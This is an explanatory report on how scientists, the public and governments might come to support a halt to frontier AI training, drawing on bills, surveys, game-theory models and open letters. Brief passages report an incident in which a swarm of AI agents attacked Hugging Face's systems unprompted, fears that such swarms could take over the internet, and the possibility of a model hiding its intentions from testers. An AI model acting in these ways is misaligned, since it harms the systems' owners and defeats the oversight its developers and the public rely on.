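# How scientists, the public and governments could come to support a halt to frontier AI training

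## What a halt would mean and who would have to agree

The proposed halt to frontier AI training would stop developers from making AI models more capable than existing ones until a stated condition is met. Its supporters include AI researchers, campaigners, some legislators and some employees of the companies that would have to stop. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills that would impose a halt in the United States. Both bills went to committee and neither has become law, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026).

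Developers make an AI model by training it. Computers run huge numbers of examples and practice tasks through a network of adjustable numbers, changing the numbers a little each time to improve the network's output. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Frontier training is the training of models at least as capable as the best anyone has made so far. It takes so many chips and so much money that only a few companies do it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

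A government can restrict deployment, the release of a finished model to users, without restricting training. American officials did so in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. A halt would apply earlier, by stopping developers from training the next models.

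People who want a halt fear different things. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, lists economic obsolescence, the loss of freedom and control, threats to national security and possibly human extinction. Two newer worries became prominent in 2026, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, raised both in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors with little or no human work. Amodei thinks this process is starting across the industry and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second comes from an incident that July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, without being asked to. He fears that within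 6 to 12 months a swarm with the same faults could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

Amodei nevertheless opposes a halt. What he wants is slower progress, and the difference is easy to lose.

### Pacing, pausing, halting and banning

Pacing means slowing frontier development without stopping it. Under Amodei's definition, companies take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. His plan has three steps. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can check compliance.

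In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter that did not go as far as calling for a halt. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparation for later coordination and not for a change in the current speed of development.

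Press coverage can blur the difference between pacing and halting. Devor, in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*, wrote that Amodei favoured government-enforced pacing, "or a full-on pause". But Amodei had written in the essay Devor was reporting on that pacing does not mean halting training. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

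A pause is a halt that its supporters mean to be temporary. The best-known demand for one came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The pause that Sanders and Casar propose would instead last until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence has its full staff and its safety rules in place. Until then, under the House version that The Standard describes, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above 10²⁵ operations, a limit that the department's head would adjust every year. Sanders used the image of a car heading for a cliff to argue that slowing down is not enough: "You don't just ease up on the gas pedal. You hit the brakes," as quoted in Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026).

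Other supporters want a halt to last until there is evidence of safety, rather than until a set date or an administrative milestone. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a prohibition that would stay until scientists broadly agreed that developers would proceed safely and keep the technology under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. Meeting those conditions could take three years or fifty. The prohibition covers only superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, so developers could keep training models better than today's as long as they fell short of that level. A halt to frontier training would set the limit lower, at or near the level of the best current models.

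A permanent ban has no condition for ending, although a later legislature could repeal it. Sanders and Casar's bill combines one with their pause. Once the rules existed, companies could resume training advanced models, but superintelligence and what Casar calls "AI building AI" would stay illegal. The bill defines superintelligence to include systems that surpass people across most cognitive tasks and systems capable of planning humanity's destruction or disempowerment. President Trump used the phrase differently when he suggested to the UN General Assembly that the world rename AI itself "super intelligence" (Scripps News, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

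What a treaty limits also matters, because an agreement that governments call a halt might only slow AI development. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty that caps the computing power used in any one training run. He notes that AI would keep improving even if governments set the cap below the size of current runs, because developers would still find better data and more efficient methods.

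### The danger, the remedy and the moment

Anyone who backs a halt now has accepted three claims: that frontier training is seriously dangerous, that a halt would reduce the danger, and that their own company or country should stop at this point. A person can be fully convinced of the first and reject the other two, so growing alarm about AI does not necessarily mean growing support for a halt.

A little arithmetic shows how far apart the danger and the remedy can lie. Let *q* be the probability of disaster without a halt, *D* the harm it would do, *r* the share of that risk which a halt would remove, and *C* the cost of delay (cures that arrive late, growth forgone). A halt is worth its cost if

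*q* × *r* × *D* > *C*.

People who agree about the danger can still disagree about a halt. Suppose two people both put the risk of disaster at 10% and think disaster would be 50 times as bad as the delay. They should then favor a halt only if it would remove more than a fifth of the risk. One may think it would remove nearly all of the risk, and so support it. The other may oppose it, thinking that careful developers would stop while careless ones carried on and built the most advanced AI first, which would increase the risk.

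Amodei's reasons for rejecting a halt are largely of this sort. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely if they take care. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. His views on timing have changed, though he has been worried about AI throughout. He writes that a slowdown made little sense to him in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones; studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk.

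Even companies that are open to slowing down may not agree to do so if they doubt that competitors will join them. According to a Bloomberg report that Devor cites, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company was open to slowing development but that he worried competitors would not want to coordinate. The employees' July letter similarly says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

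A promise to stop in the future also doesn't settle whether to stop now. In a letter to AI companies, Sanders quoted their past commitments. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause scaling if its models outgrew its safety procedures. Meta said in 2025 that it would stop developing a model that reached its critical risk threshold if it could not mitigate the risk, and OpenAI made a similar statement that year. Sanders called the companies' present conduct a betrayal of these commitments. A company can reply that the condition hasn't been met yet, and outsiders will find this hard to refute because the company usually assesses the condition itself.

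Conversely, people can join in one demand without sharing a view of the danger. Two of the employees who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill gave different reasons in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and he objects to the gamble itself.

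### The burden of proof

People disagree about all three claims, so it matters a great deal whether training continues in the meantime. That determines whether the burden of proof falls on those who want to stop or those who want to continue.

The same expert opinions can lead to a halt or to continued training, depending on what the experts must agree on. For example, a panel of 100 experts might need 80 votes for a consensus, with 40 members who think the next generation of models is too dangerous to train, 35 who think it is safe, and 25 who don't know. Training would continue under a rule that stops it only once the experts agree on the danger, because supporters of a halt are 40 votes short. It would stop under a rule that requires them to agree on its safety first, because the developers are 45 votes short. Under the second rule, supporters of a halt don't have to persuade anyone who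 is undecided, because the halt stays in force as long as at least 21 experts either think the models are too dangerous or don't know.

The Statement on Superintelligence puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Sanders and Casar would do the same by requiring federal approval before any company deployed an advanced system. Amodei's remark that Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe AI was impossible puts the burden on those who want a halt, since training continues until someone shows him that safe AI is impossible. The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 also puts the burden on them, since, as The Standard notes, it rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models.

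The case for making developers prove safety is that a needless halt wastes time but can be lifted, while a catastrophe might be beyond repair. Opponents answer that lost time is not always recoverable either. Amodei, explaining why he feels the benefits of AI are urgent, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. And if a rival state kept training during a halt, lifting it would not restore the lost lead. These losses are serious, but they are a much stronger objection to a long halt, or one that only some countries observe, than to a short one that every country observes.

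A divided scientific community can sustain a requirement to prove safety, but a legislature or a group of governments must first impose it, and they will want to know how it ends. Finke looked at comparable agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none that states when the whole treaty would lapse because it had achieved its purpose. A council of experts could decide when training was safe, but governments might weigh the risks differently and resent the loss of sovereignty. Companies would work to satisfy the wording of any condition regardless of its purpose, and others might fight to keep the limits after the danger had passed. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for safe development, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. This would let governments sign before agreeing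 on what would count as proof of safety.

### A game with two players

A simple game can model the fear that a rival will carry on. Two players, either companies or governments, each choose to halt or race without knowing what the other will do. The table shows one player's payoffs, and the other player faces the same table. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

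| | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 5 (or 3) | 1 |

Suppose first that a player gets 5 for racing while the rival halts, 4 if both halt, 1 if both race, and 0 for halting while the rival races. Each player does better by racing, whatever the rival does, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 4 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. More trust would not help, because even a player who was certain that the rival would halt would do better by racing.

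Now suppose racing alone is worth 3. The best reply to a rival who halts is to halt too, which is worth 4 rather than 3, but the best reply to a rival who races is still to race. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if and only if it trusts the other to show restraint too. If a player thinks the rival will halt with probability *p*, halting is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so halting is better when *p* is more than 50%. More generally, if racing alone is worth some amount *T* below 4, halting is better when *p* is more than 1/(5 − *T*). That threshold is two-thirds when *T* is 3.5 and one-third when *T* is 2.

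The value a government gives *T* depends on how dangerous it believes the race to be. It will put *T* high if it expects the winner to dominate the world, and low if it expects the winner to lose control of its own AI. But both players have to believe in the danger. If one puts *T* at 3 and the other at 5, the second will race whatever happens, the first can work this out, and both race. Even when both put it at 3, each may race because it doesn't know what the other thinks. They lack common knowledge, a state in which everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. The Future of Life Institute says the aim of its 2025 statement is to create common knowledge.

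Verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement, works on trust, and it can also change the payoffs. Go back to the prisoner's dilemma, with 5 for racing alone, and suppose that inspectors catch any cheat halfway through the agreed term, whereupon the honest side starts racing too. The cheat gets 5 for half the term and 1 for the other half, an average of 3. The honest side averages 0.5 instead of 0. The dilemma has become an assurance game, and an easier one than before: a player now needs to think the rival only one-third likely to halt. (This assumes that a half-term's head start confers no lasting advantage. If it does, inspectors must be quicker.)

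The two games are hard for an outsider to tell apart. In both, the payoff is 4 for a joint halt and 1 for a joint race, so an executive in either could sincerely offer to stop if the rivals did. The difference would appear only after the rivals had stopped. A company's willingness to accept checks that would expose cheating is better evidence than its offer to stop, so Anthropic's decision to admit embedded evaluators before its competitors had agreed to anything carries some weight.

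Some players are in neither game. Someone who expects large benefits from AI and thinks careful development is safe may prefer a joint race to a joint halt. In that case, neither trust nor inspection will get them to stop. They would have to change their mind about the danger or about whether a halt is the right remedy.

### The routes and the people on them

Scientists, including those inside the companies, can establish how serious the danger is, which can lower the expected benefit of racing alone. They can also show that they agree by making joint statements, and they may judge when a halt should end. The public influences politicians, who gain or lose support depending on the position they take. For this to work, people must worry about AI and the issue must also have salience, which is the weight voters give an issue compared with others.

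The companies can pledge to stop or slow down if their rivals do the same, though Amodei warns that some forms of coordination among them would be legally difficult without government support. National legislators can change the payoffs by imposing penalties. In the table above, any expected penalty above 1 for racing makes halting the better choice for a company whatever its competitors do. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for some violations. Their bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, the Los Angeles Times reports, and Trump has resisted calls for greater oversight.

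No legislature can do the same to another country. Finke, who puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, imagines a treaty between the NATO members and China that the parties would honor mainly out of fear for their reputations. The United States and China would both have to want the agreement, and each would need a way to check on the other. Trump told the General Assembly in September that he wanted no part of international AI regulation, according to Scripps News. He spoke the day before the Security Council session at which two AI chief executives said they were willing to slow down.

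## What AI researchers believe about the danger and about pausing

Surveys are a better guide than open letters to how close AI researchers are to backing a halt, because they also reach researchers who would have refused to sign. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the latest round, about half the respondents saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an AI catastrophe. As many respondents wanted faster progress as wanted slower progress.

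### The AI Impacts surveys

In the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. They asked some respondents how likely advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Even so, 68% of respondents thought that AI able to outperform people at every task would more likely turn out well than badly.

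Among the 1,321 people who answered the extinction question, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, whose answers clustered around 10%. But he suspects the models were repeating their training data, which may include the surveys themselves, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

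AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the details. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five major conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the same question was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across this and two other versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more.

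The doubling of the median probably exaggerates the change, since the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People often pick round numbers when asked for a probability, so the median can double if a modest number of respondents switch from 5% to 10%.

The survey also asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. Of the respondents, 34% chose a faster pace than now, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. If the two questions went to similar groups, at least about a sixth of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more but did not choose a slower pace, since 51% put the risk that high and only 34% chose slower.

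### The forecasters' panel

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, produced lower estimates. The institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events) for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. According to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, the experts' median estimates were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, and the superforecasters' were 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%.

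An expert who held exactly these median views would place only about a sixteenth of the century's risk before 2030. Such a person could take the danger seriously and still think it too early to stop. The panel's expectations about technology fit this view. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. The institute's standard is demanding, since the system must outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

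### How wording, silence and selection change the answers

Small changes in a survey question can change the results a lot. In the 2023 survey, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment a probability above 10%, depending on how the researchers asked, according to a passage quoted in IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. Only 38% gave a probability of at least 10% to "extremely bad" outcomes of high-level AI, although that phrase seems to cover at least as many outcomes. The 2024 respondents put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. Portfolio reports that the researchers don't know why the gap is so large.

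The public is even more sensitive to wording. In an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the public's median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the phrasing changed. Researchers may not be that suggestible, but they too are guessing about an event without precedent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes AI Impacts for framing its question around extinction. Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method because of misunderstandings.

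Estimates of the danger also depend on how catastrophe is defined. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts from late 2025. For 18 of the 24 risks they considered, the experts saw more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years under business as usual. The forecasters' panel gave a figure of only 0.3%, but its threshold was roughly 800 million deaths, whereas these experts could count a million deaths, or a loss of $100 billion, as catastrophic. Campaigners for a halt and their opponents could therefore each accurately quote the study that suits them.

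Nine out of ten people whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not take part. If 51% of those who answered put the risk at 10% or more, but only 30% of the others would have done so, the share among everyone invited would be 0.1 × 51% + 0.9 × 30%, or about 32%. Grace and colleagues looked for this kind of bias in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but it can't rule out a difference in worry between the two groups, because nobody knows how worried the people who didn't answer are.

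Another gap is that AI Impacts probably underrepresents employees of frontier companies, the people a halt would affect most. It draws its names from publications, and these companies now publish less at the venues it uses. Outsiders learn these employees' views through interviews and resignations instead, and the most worried may be the most willing to talk. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research recorded with current and former employees. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not a representative sample.

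Individual estimates of extinction risk also differ in their timeframes and conditions. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown, which suggests he thinks such measures would lower the risk.

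Asking a different group can change the estimate more than any rewording of the question put to researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject answered a version of the AI Impacts question before it began. Attendees of a 2026 summit on existential security, most of them leading figures in AI safety and related fields, answered a similar question.

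| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no time limit | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | The same | 10% |
| Forecasting panel's experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2.4% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 (59 people) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
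| Harvard audience | Extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development is unimpeded | about 50% |

The share of experts who are hopeful about AI also depends on who is surveyed. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33% of AI practitioners viewed AI's long-term impact favorably. A year earlier, the Pew Research Center found 56% among the experts it surveyed.

### Why experts disagree

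Selection may explain part of the gap between AI experts and superforecasters. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023, 42% of the selected domain experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. The experts were therefore a poor sample of their profession, though they could still be right, since people may go to such meetings because they have already studied the danger.

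The institute then ran a project with people who were worried about AI and people who were skeptical of the danger, to find out why they disagreed. In the typical pairing, their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 22.7 percentage points apart. Members of each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem, yet neither group moved much toward the other. They also looked for "cruxes", developments by 2030 that would change people's minds. One of the best they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about 1.2 percentage points.

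Their views were closer over a much longer period. The skeptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the worried group 40%, to AI causing severe harm within the next thousand years, such as a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon the harm would come and how extreme it would be, which makes it less likely that a few more years of evidence will produce a consensus. However, the participants chose their cruxes before the events of 2026, so the project can't show how they would have reacted to something like the July attack on Hugging Face.

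Experts are also unsure of their own forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to individual experts' uncertainty and about half to disagreement between experts. An expert who gives a forecast of 5% may have little confidence in that number, which leaves some room for persuasion.

### Why people who fear AI may oppose a pause

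In 2023, a group of researchers, forecasters and campaigners debated whether to pause AI. Nearly all of them thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was, whether it could work and whether it would help. David Manheim, who defended a regulated pause, concluded that most of their disagreements were about predictions rather than values.

The danger that careless developers overtake careful ones during a pause shrinks as more rivals join, and also depends on how long the pause lasts. A developer two years ahead could stop for a little less than two years and still be ahead when it resumed, although it would have to guess the size of its lead. Finke estimates a gap of seven months between American and Chinese models, which would allow a much shorter pause. SMARTmania reports that Irving thinks companies overstate how far they face a pure coordination problem, and that they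 could stop unilaterally.

A pause in some countries could also push research into others. Nora Belrose argued in the debate that developers in pausing countries would secretly rent hardware abroad, and that the least safety-conscious researchers would take jobs where training continued. Manheim answered that treaties can do some good without working perfectly, and cited the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning. Frontier training is harder to relocate than researchers are, because governments can restrict exports of the advanced chips it needs. Those restrictions can delay the move, but other countries will eventually make good enough chips of their own.

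Another worry, known in the field as compute overhang, is that people could keep making and stockpiling chips during a pause in training. If the computing power available for the largest run doubled every year, a developer could follow a two-year pause with a run four times as large as its last. Capabilities might then jump instead of rising in steps that researchers could study. Governments could reduce the jump by limiting chip stocks during the pause, or by raising the permitted size of a run in stages afterwards. The parties would also have to negotiate and police either measure.

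Another objection to a pause is that it could slow alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones, which is why in 2023 Amodei saw little use in a slowdown. Supporters of a pause can reply that researchers would keep the existing models and still have a great deal to learn from them. People who find the objection persuasive often favor pausing just before AI becomes dangerous, but they need a way to recognize that moment, which would be easy to miss if a model hid its intentions from its testers.

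The objection that delay carries its own risks is harder to answer, because it applies even if everyone complies. Some people who fear AI also expect other disasters, such as engineered pandemics, that advanced AI might help to prevent. Someone might put the chance of such a disaster at 50% over the next century and think AI would remove it entirely. A steady risk of that size is about 0.7% a year, so a two-year pause would add about 1.4 percentage points of risk. If the pause cut the risk from AI by 4 points, it would still be worthwhile. A twenty-year halt would add about 13 points, so it would need to cut the risk from AI by much more. It therefore matters to this person whether a pause would end on time. Matthew Barnett warned in the debate that it might not, and gave the ban on above-ground nuclear tests as an example of a temporary moratorium that became permanent. A fixed expiry date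 would help, though governments could extend it.

One objection to a pause is that it might concentrate power. Quintin Pope opposed rules that would leave AI in the hands of a few big companies that were supposedly safer than the rest. His objection is strong against a system of permits for favored developers but weaker against a halt that also binds the leading companies, because racing also favors the few companies that can afford frontier training. Enforcing a halt would still give governments new powers over computing, and how much that matters depends on which governments hold them.

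### When a failed pause makes things worse

Several of these objections are about pauses that break down. An invented example shows how much this possibility matters. Suppose a pause would cut the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points if it held, but add 2 points if it failed, because careful developers would have lost ground to careless ones. Let *h* be the probability that it holds. The expected change in the risk, in percentage points, is

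2 × (1 − *h*) − 4 × *h* = 2 − 6*h*.

This is negative only when *h* is above one-third, so only then does the pause reduce the risk on average. Suppose two researchers both put the risk at 10% without a pause, and agree on what a pause would do if it held and if it failed. One thinks the pause has a 60% chance of holding, expects it to lower the risk to 8.4%, and supports it. The other gives it a 20% chance, expects the risk to rise to 10.8%, and opposes it.

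A higher estimate of the risk doesn't necessarily change the threshold. A third researcher who puts the risk at 20% might expect both effects of a pause to be twice as large, with the risk falling by 8 percentage points if the pause holds and rising by 4 if it fails. The pause would still have to be more than one-third likely to hold to reduce the risk on average.

Researchers' estimates of the danger matter more once delay itself is counted as a harm. If the delay is as bad as one extra percentage point of risk, whether or not the pause holds, the researchers who put the danger at 10% need *h* to be above 50%, and the one who puts it at 20% needs *h* to be above 42%. On these numbers, doubling someone's estimate of the danger lowers the confidence they need by only 8 percentage points. Supporters of a pause might therefore win over more researchers with a credible plan for compliance than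 with further warnings.

### How close researchers are to agreement

In the 2024 survey, 72% of AI researchers wanted more work on safety, or much more. But Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry when they could answer in their own words. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, against 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance but worries every day about deepfakes may prefer rules on deepfakes to a halt in training.

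Experts agree more about the benefits of slower AI progress than their split over pace suggests. According to Insider.gr, the forecasting panel's optimists and pessimists both thought the risk would be considerably lower if AI capabilities advanced more slowly and society had time to adapt. When the institute told them to assume rapid progress, both groups roughly doubled their risk estimates. However, the comparison assumed slower progress without anyone having to enforce it. Experts remain divided on whether a pause could slow progress without the side effects its critics fear.

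In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, only 9% of researchers chose a "much slower" pace, up from 5% a year earlier. A newer but much smaller poll suggests that opinion may have moved since. The news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in early October 2026, and nearly 40% wanted frontier development slowed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports what seems to be the same poll and says that more than half favored slowing or stopping. If it is the same poll, more than a tenth wanted to stop altogether. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of nearly 10 points, so the poll can't establish how far opinion has shifted since 2024. Researchers who want the whole world to slow down may also not want their own company or country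 to go first.

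## How scientists make a joint demand for restraint

An AI researcher who privately wants the field to stop has good reasons to keep quiet. Colleagues may find the view alarmist, managers may resent it, and one more voice probably changes nothing. These reasons weaken as others speak up, so whether a researcher signs a public statement depends partly on who has already signed it.

### From private worry to public signatures

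In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of such decisions in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose ten researchers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 for signing a statement. The researcher with threshold 0 signs first, which is enough for the researcher with threshold 1. Those two signatures are enough for the next researcher, and so on until all ten have signed. But if the second researcher's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only the first would sign, because everyone else would need at least two earlier signatures.

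The average threshold has risen by only 0.1, but the number of signatures has fallen from ten to one. So a short list of signatures is weak evidence that few people agree with a statement.

How organizers collect names also affects whether people sign. Everyone in the second group would still be willing to sign if the other nine did, so an organizer could privately ask each of them how many co-signatories they wanted, find that ten names would satisfy everyone, and publish all ten at once. Organizers can also let people sign anonymously, though an anonymous signature probably does less to encourage the next person.

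A public list of names creates common knowledge that a survey can't. A researcher who reads that a third of the field wants slower progress still doesn't know which colleagues those are, or whether they have seen the same figure. Employees of Google and OpenAI made a similar point in an open letter about military uses of AI. They accused government officials of trying to divide the companies, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand," as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

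### Four statements, 2023–2026

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in frontier AI training, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks; Stuart Russell, coauthor of a standard AI textbook; and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

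*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for AI developers to stop together when tests reveal a danger, points out that the six-month length in early calls for a moratorium was not tied to anything the models could do. It also cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", though the experts didn't have to say what would count as sufficiently dangerous.

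Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, reports that hundreds of prominent people signed it. They included Bengio, his fellow Turing laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Because the statement did not call for a halt, the heads of AI laboratories could sign it alongside people who had just asked them to pause. It may have helped bring about the first international summit on AI safety, which the British government held in November 2023, although ministers had many other reasons to be thinking about AI that year.

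The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 again made a demand, calling for a conditional prohibition on superintelligence. The AI Safety Newsletter counted over 50,000 signatories and described them as a bipartisan coalition. Anyone could sign, so the total is weak evidence of scientific opinion. Hinton and Bengio signed again, but the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic did not. Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later drafted a treaty to show what such a prohibition could look like, but conceded that the political will for it did not yet exist.

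"Pacing the Frontier", a letter published in July 2026, came from people working at AI companies. They wanted society to have "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of names on the day the letter appeared, when it had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. Within days the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

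These numbers are impressive, but signing carried little risk for the many employees whose bosses had already signed. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It is surprising, then, that 267 people, nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories, chose to stay anonymous.

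Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that President Trump has since rejected calls for a slowdown because he fears losing ground to China.

### Why vague statements win more signatures

Seventy of the July signatories left public comments, and they want very different things. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thinks the world may soon urgently need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't believe the current pace is dangerous yet. Luke Bennett, also of Anthropic, sees "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down", whereas Danny Sawyer of Google thinks a badly handled attempt at pacing could do more harm than good. He signed because he would rather see the attempt planned than made in a panic.

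Some signatories disagree about what slowing down means. Grace Atwood of Anthropic takes it to mean putting more of the industry's effort into safety, not doing less research and development. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while its competitors advance. Lauren Deason of Meta signed but said people would need "much more clarity" about what the ability to pace AI was supposed to be.

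Journalists also described the request differently. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported a request for tools to slow AI down if that became necessary. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories had urged the government to slow development.

Suppose that out of 100 researchers, 15 want a halt now, 25 want a slowdown but not a halt, 45 want only the option of a slowdown, and 15 want none of these. If each will sign anything that asks for no more than they want, a call for a halt gets 15 signatures, a call for a slowdown gets 40, and a call for the option gets 85. If each also insists on at least 20 co-signatories, the call for a halt loses all 15 of its signatures, while the other two calls keep theirs.

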